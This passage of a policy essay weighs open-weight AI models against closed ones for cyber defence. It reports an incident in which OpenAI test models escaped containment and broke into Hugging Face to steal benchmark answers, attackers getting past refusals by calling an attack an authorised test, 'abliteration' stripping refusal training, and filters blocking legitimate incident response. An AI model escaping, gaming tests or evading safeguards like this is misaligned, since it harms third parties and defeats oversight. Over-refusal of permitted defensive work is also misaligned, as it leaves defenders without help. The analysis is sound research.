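Limits tied to a particular skill avoid this problem. A regulator could require extra safeguards for any model that reliably completes a realistic network attack, whatever other models can do. Such a rule would still work if open models caught up with closed ones, but testing would become harder. While open models trail, evaluators can study a new skill in a closed model and prepare tests before an open model acquires it. If the lag disappeared, an open model could be the first to have the skill, and evaluators would have only the time between the model's completion and the release of its weights to prepare tests and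 recognise the danger. For GLM-5.3, that was about two weeks.

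## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

A closed model gives defenders a head start until an open model matches it. Attackers and defenders then have the same tool, and the case for open weights depends on who gains more from it.

The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to defend. Political scientists first used the idea to study wars over territory. If a country must spend $3 million on its army to defeat a neighbour that spends $1 million on defence, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define a balance only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of opponents. The same criminals might find a bank hard to rob and a hospital easy, so nobody can give a single balance for AI.

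Death rates from war show no clear long-run trend despite enormous changes in weapons, and some people take this as a sign that new technology rarely shifts the balance between attackers and defenders for long. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that deaths in conflict don't measure that balance. Nuclear missiles, for example, are very hard to defend against, but fear of retaliation has kept governments from using them since 1945. Fear of retaliation deters anonymous hackers much less.

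### What makes a technology defensive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that people can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. In biology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying work on biological weapons.

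Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, develops a similar idea in *d/acc* (2025), which calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build tools that work better for protection than for destruction, without handing more power to central authorities. Air filters, for example, remove viruses from a room whoever owns them, and an attacker gains nothing by buying one.

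The same open-weight frontier model can help someone fix a software vulnerability or exploit it, so it isn't inherently defensive. Developers can make narrower models that are defensive, such as the screening model Shieldstral, but people want frontier models because they can do many different tasks. Calling a frontier model a defensive technology therefore means predicting that defenders will gain more than attackers when both have it.

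Buterin criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. He argues that if attacking is easier than defending, spreading power widely leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody taking permanent control by offering protection. He also distrusts central control, because governments and armies can cause disasters themselves. His argument supports open models only where defence is easy enough or people make it so.

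*You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* argues that technologies have no fixed offense-defense balance of their own, and that even defensive ones such as anti-missile systems can be very destabilising. A country that can shoot down its enemy's missiles may feel freer to strike first. The essay makes a partial exception for AI and biotechnology, where it describes some defensive acceleration as very promising.

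### When both sides find more flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe used a simple mathematical model to study what happens when attackers and defenders both get better at finding software flaws. They focused on zero-days, which are flaws that an attacker knows about but the defenders don't.

Suppose a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, and the defender independently finds D. The chance that the defender missed any particular flaw is (N − D) / N, so the attacker can expect to end up with this many zero-days:

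S = A × (N − D) / N

If a program has ten flaws and each side finds one, the attacker will have an average of 0.9 zero-days (flaws the defender hasn't found), because the two sides will rarely find the same one. If each side finds five, the average rises to 2.5. If each side finds all ten, the attacker has none. Better tools therefore help attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

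This assumes that a flaw becomes useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, but defenders don't repair everything they find. If they repair only a share r of those flaws, the formula becomes S = A × (1 − rD/N). The last column of the table adds this repair share to the original model, with r set at 40 percent.

| Flaws each side finds, out of ten | Usable by the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Usable if they repair 40 percent |
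|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 |

If defenders repair half or less of the flaws they find, attackers keep gaining as both sides improve, and defenders never reach the later stage that favours them. So the benefit of an open model that finds flaws depends heavily on how quickly people repair them.

Programmers also add new flaws whenever they write code, so defenders can clear a program of flaws only if they find them faster than programmers add them.

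The model also assumes that the two sides search independently. Defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws, because each flaw they fix is more likely to be one an attacker would have used. A 2005 study argued that attackers seldom rediscover flaws that defenders have found, and a later RAND study supported this. But Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that automated tools may overlap more than human experts do. That possible overlap is one of the better arguments for open weights, because a programmer who runs the same AI model as the attackers would probably find many of the same flaws. The programmer can also run it before publishing the code, when attackers can't yet search it.

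Some contests never come to favour the defender. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 90 percent chance of hitting. On average, one missile gets through if the enemy fires ten, and ten get through if it fires a hundred. Shooting down one missile does nothing to stop the next. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path.

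The difference between software and missiles suggests four questions to ask about any harm:

- Can defenders fix a weakness for good, or must they stop each attack separately?
- How quickly does a fix reach everyone who needs it?
- What does each side have to pay?
- Is one successful attack enough to do most of the damage?

### Software flaws

Software fixes tend to be permanent. Correcting faulty code removes the flaw from every copy that receives the update, and sending the update to another copy costs almost nothing.

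The speed of updates varies far more. Browsers, for example, get them much sooner than hospital equipment does. Suppose programmers repair 80 percent of the flaws that defenders find, and 60 percent of users install each repair before attackers exploit the flaw. The average user is protected against only 48 percent of those flaws, below the halfway point in the calculation above. Users who update promptly could be safer than before, while the rest could be in more danger.

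Wide access probably saves attackers more time and money than it saves defenders. De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that open-weight models reduce the expertise, resources and time an attack requires. People with basic technical knowledge can attempt attacks that were previously beyond them, and criminal groups can run more operations with less overhead. States already have skilled hackers, so AI mainly lets them work faster and at a larger scale.

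AI also saves defenders money by searching code, watching networks for intruders and helping staff respond to alerts. But De Gregorio warns that false alarms can overwhelm the staff who check them, and that attackers can design malware to fool AI detectors. Defenders also need to protect every system they own, because an attacker needs only one way in.

Defenders who have access to a model won't necessarily use it. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, puts AI adoption at 55 percent among European enterprises but only 17 percent among small and medium-sized ones in its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*. A criminal, by contrast, can start using a new model the day it comes out. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure it, but would also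 burden organisations that can't afford better equipment.

A single break-in usually harms one organisation, and others can learn from it. That gives defenders time to recover, unless the attack spreads by itself or disables something many people share, such as a power grid.

### What defenders have found and repaired

According to Axios, Zhipu credits its GLM models with discovering over 2,400 security flaws, more than 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Some were in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system that runs most servers) and in widely used VMware and Apache software. Zhipu announced the total alongside GLM-5.3, but it covers GLM models generally. The company also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for their maintainers.

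If those findings hold up, they are a real benefit to defenders. But Zhipu counted its own models' discoveries, and Axios reports how many flaws the models found, not how many were repaired. In the calculation above, 2,400 discoveries could make users much safer or give attackers more to exploit, depending on how many were repaired. The figure of more than 10,000 vulnerabilities from Anthropic's Project Glasswing also counts discoveries, and those came from a closed model.

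DARPA, the US military's research agency, also measured repairs in its AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams built systems that searched open-source programs for flaws and wrote patches without human help. In the August 2025 final, the systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them, or 80 percent. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11, or 61 percent. The average task cost about $152.

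Those repair rates are high enough for defenders to benefit, if users install the patches. The teams also agreed to publish their systems as open source, so other defenders can use them. But most of the systems relied on closed models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The competition is therefore good evidence that openly released security tools help defenders, but only indirect evidence that open weights do.

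### Attacks that may have used open models

In August 2026 the Israeli security company Dream reported that AI agents had broken into government systems in Asia. The *Financial Times* identified the systems as Taiwanese. Dream had found the attackers' archive of about 1,400 files. According to SecureWorld's *Inside the First Confirmed Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack on a Government* (2026), the agents worked in twelve waves over about four days in July, with up to eight active at once. They mapped 21 connected systems, cracked 85 employee accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. They also scanned a nuclear safety agency and several energy companies for weaknesses.

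The attack was less autonomous than that title suggests. Blanchard and Satter (2026) report in *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* that Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed that hackers had attacked government agencies in July, but described a mixture of manual work and AI agents. Cris Thomas, a security researcher they interviewed, pointed out that a capable person had to choose the target and set the objective. The ministry said the affected agencies had dealt with the incident.

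Nobody has shown that the attackers in the Taiwan case used an open-weight model. The parts known to be open are Hermes and OpenClaw, programs that let a model use tools and carry out long tasks, and such programs also work with closed models. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* attributes the attack to eight open-source models, but it also quotes Collin Hogue-Spears of the security company Black Duck, who says that Dream's report never identifies the model and that the number eight refers to agents. The models at first refused some steps, and the attackers got around this by describing the operation as an authorised security test, which they could do without access to a model's weights.

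The agents got in through mistakes the agencies could have fixed beforehand, such as predictable passwords and test features left online. They also searched for unknown flaws, but TechRadar's expert notes that this produced no confirmed exploit against the live systems. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd told SecureWorld that AI has made a capable intrusion far cheaper while the cost of defence "hasn't moved at all". That is too pessimistic as a general claim, because AI has also made it cheaper to find and repair flaws, although in this case the agencies hadn't made even the inexpensive repairs.

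A second case involves DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a Chinese-speaking hacker who had DeepSeek choose targets, find exploit tools and launch attacks without human intervention. Cybersecurity Dive reports that these automated attempts failed, one because the flaw required a setting the target hadn't turned on, and another because the target required users to log in. The hacker did better by hand, exploiting flaws in two other products. Ampcus Cyber's *Chinese-Speaking Actor Uses DeepSeek and Hermes Agent for Autonomous Cyberattacks* adds that, working by hand, the hacker stole data from three organisations and ran commands on the systems of eleven more.

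Unit 42's researchers believed that this hacker worked independently of any government. The case shows an attacker trying to use a model from an open-weight developer, but it is weak evidence that the model added much danger. The hacker may not have downloaded any weights, since DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service and Cybersecurity Dive refers to DeepSeek's "AI platform".

Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and malware development. The timing suggests that AI helped, but the increase could have other causes too. The number of attacks is also a poor measure of damage. Taiwan's security bureau counted an average of 2.63 million Chinese cyberattacks a day on the island's key infrastructure in 2025, according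 to Blanchard and Satter, and most of them can't have been serious.

Public reports probably undercount attacks that use open models. De Gregorio notes that investigators struggle to trace an attack to a particular open-weight model because the user can keep all activity out of any developer's records. CFG cites a large espionage campaign that used AI agents, which Anthropic was able to uncover because it can monitor the people who use its models. Dream learned about the intrusion in Taiwan only because it found the attackers' files. A regulator who compared only the number of known cases would underestimate the risk from open models.

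### Biology

Biology favours defenders less than software does on all four questions. A vaccine protects against one virus or a group of related ones, so an attacker could switch to a different virus. Health workers have to deliver a vaccine to each person, while a virus spreads by itself. The attack may cost much less than the defence, and a single release could be enough for it to succeed.

In his July reply on Anthropic's website, Dario Amodei uses Operation Warp Speed to show how slow such a defence can be. The US government spent billions of dollars on the programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. The first ones were ready within a year, which was extraordinarily fast, but most of the world's population had to wait longer, and millions of people died in the meantime.

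The number of possible attackers matters too. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, imagines do-it-yourself biology tools that would let almost anybody with basic training kill millions of people. If ten million people could use such tools and only one in a million wanted to kill with them, defenders would still have to stop all ten attackers.

There are four reasons to think this scenario is less likely or less deadly than it appears. The first is that information isn't the main obstacle. An attacker also has to get materials, grow a virus, keep it stable and spread it, and a chatbot can't do the laboratory work. Hong and colleagues' trial with novices was too small to show how much AI helps people do that work themselves. Amodei assumes that a future model could show people how to use widely available materials, so the disagreement is partly about how long laboratory skill will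 remain an obstacle.

Screening DNA orders could add another obstacle. Many laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of dangerous viruses and check who the customer is. This works whether the attacker used an open model, a closed model or a textbook. But an attacker will look for a company that doesn't screen, split an order among several companies or make the DNA with a laboratory machine. Screening also doesn't stop someone who gets a natural sample of a virus.

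CFG replies that the specialised datasets needed to fine-tune a model for a biological attack are often harder to get than the model itself, so governments could guard the data even after a developer has published the weights. O'Brien and colleagues rely on the same shortage of data to defend filtering. Like filtering, guarding the data would do little against a government weapons programme.

Buterin offers the most ambitious reply, which is to build defences that work against many viruses. In a scenario set in 2042, he imagines cities that test wastewater for new viruses, filter the air in buildings and give people pocket devices that detect infection. An outbreak shrinks when each infected person infects fewer than one other person on average. If each would normally infect 2.5 others, preventing more than 60 percent of those infections will end the outbreak, even without a vaccine. These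 defences come closer to a permanent fix because the same filters would also work on the next virus. But few places have built them yet, and Buterin's scenario is sixteen years away.

All four replies weaken the claim that an open model would lead to a biological catastrophe. They give much less reason to think that open models help defenders more than attackers, because DNA screening, air filters and laboratory obstacles protect people whether or not anyone publishes weights.

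Open models could still help biological defenders, for example by speeding up vaccine design, but wide access matters less here than in cybersecurity. Millions of organisations run software they need to secure, and no company could vet them all quickly. Far fewer laboratories develop vaccines, and governments already know most of them, so AI developers could vet them and give them access to a closed model. This would disadvantage smaller and poorer laboratories more than large ones, but it would avoid giving everybody the same skills.

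### Where the defensive premise holds

The claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers is most convincing for software with active maintainers and automatic updates. Defenders can search the code first, repair each flaw permanently and protect most users within days. The claim is less convincing for hospitals, factories and small firms with old equipment. Better models may eventually help them replace insecure code, but attackers can use the same models against them in the meantime.

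Some cybercrime doesn't involve a software flaw. Phishing messages, for example, trick people into giving away passwords or money, and no software update can make people immune to them. CFG cites an estimate from the EU's cybersecurity agency that more than 80 percent of phishing campaigns against the EU use AI-generated content. Defenders can filter messages and use login methods that don't depend on passwords, but some messages will still get through.

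The premise that wide access favors defenders is weak where the harm is quick and hard to reverse. A woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image gains little from having the same image generator as the person who made it. Equal access to AI would help even less against a virus that could start a pandemic, since one attacker could do the damage before defenders had time to respond.

The same model can have some skills that help defenders more and others that help attackers more. De Gregorio recommends controlling specific high-risk capabilities that tests have demonstrated, instead of restricting whole models. For software, governments could also check whether wide access helps defenders more by asking developers and users to report how many flaws they repaired and how many machines received each repair within a month. These figures would be better evidence than another count of flaws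 discovered.

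## Whether defenders can rely on closed models

A capable model helps defenders only if it works when they need it. Some supporters of open weights say that defenders need models they can run themselves. Their main example is the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. In its technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that it never planned to release, and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. The company had switched off the filters it uses on its public services to measure the models' full ability. It had also tried to keep the models off the internet.

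The models got out through a flaw in the software that supplied them with code packages. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and broke into its systems to get them. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The only customer content the models reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to tests of this kind.

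Hugging Face's AI-based monitoring system raised the alarm. Staff then had to work out what the intruder had done and which passwords and access keys it had seen. They first sent the logs to closed models. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models "refused a large part of that work".

The staff switched to Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own machines. AI agents built on it analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events to reconstruct the order of the attack, list the exposed credentials and separate real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours, while such work usually takes days. GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the code the intruder had encrypted.

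When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, it still didn't know whose models had attacked it. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on July 19 and told Hugging Face the next day.

### Why the filters blocked the investigation

Anthropic lists log analysis, incident response and taking malware apart among the benign uses that Fable 5's filters should allow. But it also builds in a "safety margin", so a request must look clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting that the filters would block more harmless requests.

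The attack logs Hugging Face had to submit contained the intruder's commands, its exploit code and traces of the channel it used to control hijacked machines. Attackers ask for help with the same things, so a filter that has only the text to go on has little basis for distinguishing them from defenders.

Other security workers had similar trouble. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief found that even the term "CVE", the standard label for a publicly catalogued flaw, often triggered the switch.

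Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch that the safeguards trigger in less than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average covers all users, most of whom probably aren't doing security work. If 4 percent of sessions involved security and the safeguards triggered in all of them, the overall rate could still be below 5 percent.

### What follows from the case

According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, David Sacks concluded that the United States should stop limiting its models on tasks that Chinese models perform without trouble. Hugging Face drew a more modest conclusion, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint on to the companies. It also advised keeping a model ready on one's own machines. The open model then serves as a backup, and organisations can still use closed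 models for other work.

The models that broke in were closed, which also complicates the claim that keeping weights private keeps people safe. But they weren't running as OpenAI's customers use them, and OpenAI concludes in its report that the guardrails on its public services would have classified the activity as unsafe. The break-in was mainly a failure to contain a test, so it provides little evidence about whether publishing weights is riskier than selling access.

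GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was good enough to investigate an attack by a model that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigators may therefore not need a model as strong as the one behind the attack. This makes the incident a weaker argument for publishing ever stronger models, since GLM-5.2 would have stayed available even if a regulator had blocked its successors. Stronger models matter more when searching software for unknown flaws, because they can find flaws that weaker ones miss.

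Hugging Face is also better prepared than most victims, because it employs AI engineers and has the hardware to run a large model. A commenter on its disclosure asked whether smaller organisations without such hardware could build a similar defence.

The closed models in this case had their ordinary safeguards in place. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders only after the attack (OpenAI, 2026). A team with approved access might have had fewer refusals, so whether defenders need their own models depends partly on how well such programmes work.

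### Closed models for approved defenders

Anthropic began Project Glasswing in April 2026 with about 50 partners. They included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, provided they met its security requirements, according to its announcement *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

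Two hundred organisations can protect many more people than they employ. If Apple fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. But a hospital investigating a break-in to its network can't use a model that only its software suppliers have.

Anthropic also runs a programme that defenders can apply to join. Its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers introduced in October, called Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Requirements rise with each tier, and individuals can apply only for the first. Anthropic may reject applicants whose identity it can't confirm or whose main business isn't defence. It is also cautious about organisations that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police, and considers whether someone could force an applicant to hand over its access.

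OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. This tier gives them GPT-5.6 Sol without the surrounding cyber filters, for work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for teams whose authorised work includes writing exploits or simulating attacks.

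By September, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organisations and workspaces for Daybreak. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support. It wants defenders to use the access within six months. American water and electricity companies, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers come first, with partner countries to follow. For a small water company, a subsidised service with training may be more useful than free weights that nobody there knows how to run.

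Both developers also reach defenders through other companies' security products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) gives the example of a tool that uses the model to write patches but doesn't let customers send the model instructions. A criminal who bought the tool couldn't simply ask for an exploit. OpenAI similarly limits access to the models to its approved partners, according to its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). These products suit routine work such as scanning code, but they are less suitable for investigating an unusual attack, when investigators need to ask questions the product's designers didn't expect.

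### The US government's role

In July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the White House had started to choose which organisations could use the newest models. One of its anonymous sources said the companies would need explicit government approval for each partner. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said companies decide their timing and scope.

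Under Anthropic's October rules, the company and the US government jointly examine every new applicant for Specialized Access. Anthropic is also working with officials to make more organisations eligible, including foreign ones. The rules don't mention a government role in the two lower access tiers.

Governments can also cut off defenders who already have access. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after it heard that someone had bypassed Fable's cyber safeguards. Anthropic had to negotiate for weeks to get them back on the market. A security team that depended on either model could have lost access, whereas downloaded weights would have kept working. Defenders outside the United States have particular reason to worry because they have little influence over American export policy.

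### Whether refusals have fallen

Many defenders still faced high refusal rates in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that its filters could block legitimate work and published a test of how often its models carry out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
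|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, the earlier specialist model | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber with Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Refusals have therefore fallen sharply for defenders in the highest tier. Daybreak Blue makes almost no difference on this test because it removes the filters around the model but leaves its refusal training in place. The test consists of tasks that resemble attacks, so Blue could still greatly help someone analyse logs.

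Anthropic has also reduced its blocks for approved users. In July, it still expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake and to block some legitimate work by approved users. People without approval can use its models to review code and sort security alerts, but according to the October rules, filters may interrupt malware analysis. Hugging Face's investigation involved that kind of material, so an unapproved team might have the same problem today.

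The companies' own figures and rules aren't enough to determine how much has changed for ordinary defenders. An independent tester could learn more by giving the current models a set of real attack logs, once with approved access and once without.

### Zhipu's delayed release

A developer can also give defenders early access and publish the weights later. Zhipu tried this with GLM-5.3, planning a delay of about two weeks from August 14. Baptista and Chen of Reuters report that the company planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users, and that it argued smaller security teams should have tools like those Anthropic's partners get.

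*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that while the weights were delayed, customers could already use GLM-5.3 through Zhipu's API or a subscription that cost as little as $18 a month. An attacker who got past Zhipu's filters therefore didn't have to wait for the weights.

According to *GLM-5.3*, by the Italian company noze, Zhipu published the model's weights on August 25, three days earlier than expected. The delay had lasted eleven days. Anyone could download the model without approval from its Hugging Face page, also titled *GLM-5.3*. By early September, the page listed 442,064 downloads, which can include several by the same person.

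Zhipu's partners therefore had at most eleven days with GLM-5.3 before everyone else could download it. By then, Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had been using Mythos Preview for about four and a half months. Zhipu's announcement may have helped defenders more than the early access did, because everyone learned from it roughly when attackers would get the model and how it scored on finding and exploiting flaws. Organisations without early access could use that warning to update their systems sooner.

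A developer could instead delay release until software makers have fixed the most serious flaws its partners found. This would make the delay more useful but harder to plan, since one slow software maker could hold up the release. Defenders without early access would also have to wait, and another developer might publish an equally capable model in the meantime.

### Speed, coverage, privacy and misuse

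| | Vetted access to a closed model | Delayed open release | Immediate open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in an emergency | Immediate for approved users; others may wait days | Immediate for partners; others wait until the weights are out | Immediate for anyone who has the model running |
| Coverage | Organisations the developer accepts, and customers of their products | A few partners, then anyone with hardware and skill | Anyone with hardware and skill |
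| Privacy | The developer usually keeps some data | The developer may see data until users can run the weights | Data can stay on the user's machines |
| Control of misuse | The developer can monitor users and withdraw access | The same, until release | None over copies that people run themselves |

According to Carrier Management (2026), Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf argued that defenders under attack need strong models "within hours or even minutes", without having to fill out an application form. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) describes being blocked by Claude in the morning and approved the same afternoon, but Anthropic aims only to respond within seven business days, and may then ask for more information. Under that target, a company that applied on July 9, when the attack on Hugging Face began, could have waited until July 20 for a response, a week after the attack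 ended.

Open models take preparation too. A team that has never run one would have to find hardware, install the model and check that it works while an attacker is inside its network. So Wolf's objection holds mainly for defenders who haven't applied for access to a closed model in advance. Those who have can start at once, unless a filter still blocks them or their access has lapsed.

Open weights have a clear advantage on privacy. Attack logs often contain working passwords and customers' data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps data from these two models for 30 days, and longer in some cases. Its verification programme also requires data retention, although some customers are exempt. The company plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. Hugging Face was still willing to send its logs to closed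 models before the filters blocked them, and described keeping the data on its own systems as a second benefit. A hospital or an intelligence agency might consider that the most important requirement.

Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse, so some of the privacy that defenders want would also help attackers hide. OpenAI monitors Daybreak users too. Since September, it has required individual members to sign in with physical security keys, which makes stolen passwords much less useful.

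Vetted access is also risky because it gives more people models with fewer safeguards. OpenAI warns that such models can cause harm through unintended behaviour as well as misuse, and advises customers to keep them away from sensitive systems and the open internet. OpenAI's researchers tried to isolate their models in July and failed. Any team that runs a capable open or closed model without filters has the same containment problem, often with fewer staff to watch for an escape.

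## Open evaluation tools and the precedents of encryption and hacking software

Evaluation tools are software and test sets that measure what a model can do or how it behaves, such as how well it writes exploits or how often it refuses requests. Governments, universities and AI companies publish many of these tools for anyone to use. Regulators face a smaller version of the question they face about open weights, because a published test of hacking skill can help a defender check a model or help someone train a model to attack better.

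### Inspect, Petri and CyberGym

The UK AI Security Institute released Inspect, a free program for testing AI models, in 2024. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results. The simplest solver sends a question once and records the answer. For a hacking task, the solver can let the model write out its reasoning, run a command on an isolated machine, read the output and repeat until it succeeds or reaches a set limit. Inspect logs each step so the tester can see why a model failed.

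CAISI, the American testing centre, used Inspect to assess Zhipu's GLM-5.2. It rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and gave each model up to 300 messages per flaw. The scorer checks for 16 achievements, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice, so a model that gets partway earns partial credit.

Anthropic's Petri tests how AI models behave. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction", such as a request to see what a model does when it finds evidence of fraud at work. An AI model called the auditor then invents the details, plays the other people in the scene and talks with the model under test. Another AI model, the judge, scores the conversation for traits such as deception. When Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 frontier models with 111 seed instructions, the tests brought out deception, attempts to undermine human oversight and cooperation with people who wanted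 to misuse the models.

A test can mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and made the tests harder to recognise. According to Anthropic, a later add-on, Dish, runs the tests with the standing instructions and surrounding software that the model has in real use.

CyberGym, from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, contains 1,507 known flaws from 188 open-source projects. A model gets a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and must produce an input that triggers the flaw. CyberGym then runs that input on the unrepaired and repaired versions. The model succeeds if the unrepaired version crashes and the repaired one doesn't, so nobody has to judge the answer. The best system in the original 2025 study scored about 12 percent, a seventh of GLM-5.3's score.

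### What outsiders can check

Zhipu published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking, safeguards or hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. CAISI tested all three. None of the 31 publicly known hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2. The model also resisted attacks that CAISI's software tailored to it for longer than other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the American closed models. A company needs to know this when deciding whether to let GLM-5.2 read its email. The findings also partly favoured a Chinese developer, though they came from an American agency.

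Outsiders can also check whether a result depends on how someone ran the test. CAISI first reproduced two of Zhipu's published results to make sure it had set up the model correctly. Without a prompt that Zhipu recommended, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower. CAISI's scores on a widely used programming test tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in settings and budgets. With an open tool, a second tester can copy the settings, or change them one at a time to find what caused a difference in scores. Japan's AI Safety Institute found its mistake with GLM-5.3 by going through the logs.

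Open evaluation tools help small developers, who can't afford to build their own. Running them is fairly cheap, as the Japanese institute's ExploitBench test showed. If a law required developers to test their models, free tools would spare startups and universities much of the cost.

Anthropic created Petri, which tests Anthropic's own models, and this is a reason to be cautious about its results. IT Brief New Zealand reports that developers, regulators and researchers think trust depends partly on methods being independent of the labs. Anthropic has handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also hosts Inspect. This reduces Anthropic's control over the code, but Petri's auditor and judge are still company-trained AI models, which may share blind spots with the model they examine.

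The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on outside testers the companies choose. This describes closed models better than open-weight ones, for which it is too strong, since CAISI and its British counterpart could test GLM-5.2 without Zhipu's permission.

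### Research that needs the weights

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, where Zhipu couldn't watch the tests or change the model between them. It tested the American models through cloud services. To measure their full ability, it used versions of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models that the public can't get, with the surrounding filters turned off. A university researcher without such access can test a closed model only with its filters on.

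Some research requires a model's weights and cannot be done through a chat window. Britain's AISI says this is true of part of its Model Transparency team's work. Arditi and colleagues also needed weights for *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which compared the internal activity of 13 open models on harmful and harmless requests. They found a single pattern in each model that largely controlled whether it refused. Suppressing the pattern made the model answer harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

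This work shows that research on weights can be as dual-use as the models themselves. Developers learned from it how shallow refusal training is, but it also gave everyone else a cheap way to remove that training. CAISI lists the technique, now known as "abliteration", among the methods for getting around an open model's safeguards.

Researchers' need for weights is a good argument for having some capable open models, but a weaker one for publishing each new frontier model. Arditi and colleagues learned a great deal from models that were well behind the best closed ones. Scientists could study abilities that only the newest models have by working with the weights on a developer's premises, although the developer would then choose who gets access.

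### Tests as training material

Developers can improve a model by having it attempt many tasks and rewarding it for success, as long as software can check whether it succeeded. CyberGym and ExploitBench provide both the tasks and the scoring. ExploitBench's partial credit would be particularly useful for training, because a weak model that never completes an exploit could still earn rewards for getting closer. OpenAI used puzzles from hacking competitions for this kind of training when it tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible.

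Withdrawing the benchmarks would probably not stop a well-funded developer, because the flaws in them are already public and hacking competitions have published many similar puzzles. CAISI, for example, built a public test from 285 challenges on a teaching platform at Arizona State University. A small group would lose more, since it would have to assemble the tasks and write the marking software itself.

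Tests can also produce dangerous material directly. CyberGym tested models on old software flaws, and some of the inputs the models generated also revealed 15 previously unreported flaws in current software. A defender would report these to the software's maintainers, but someone else might keep them secret.

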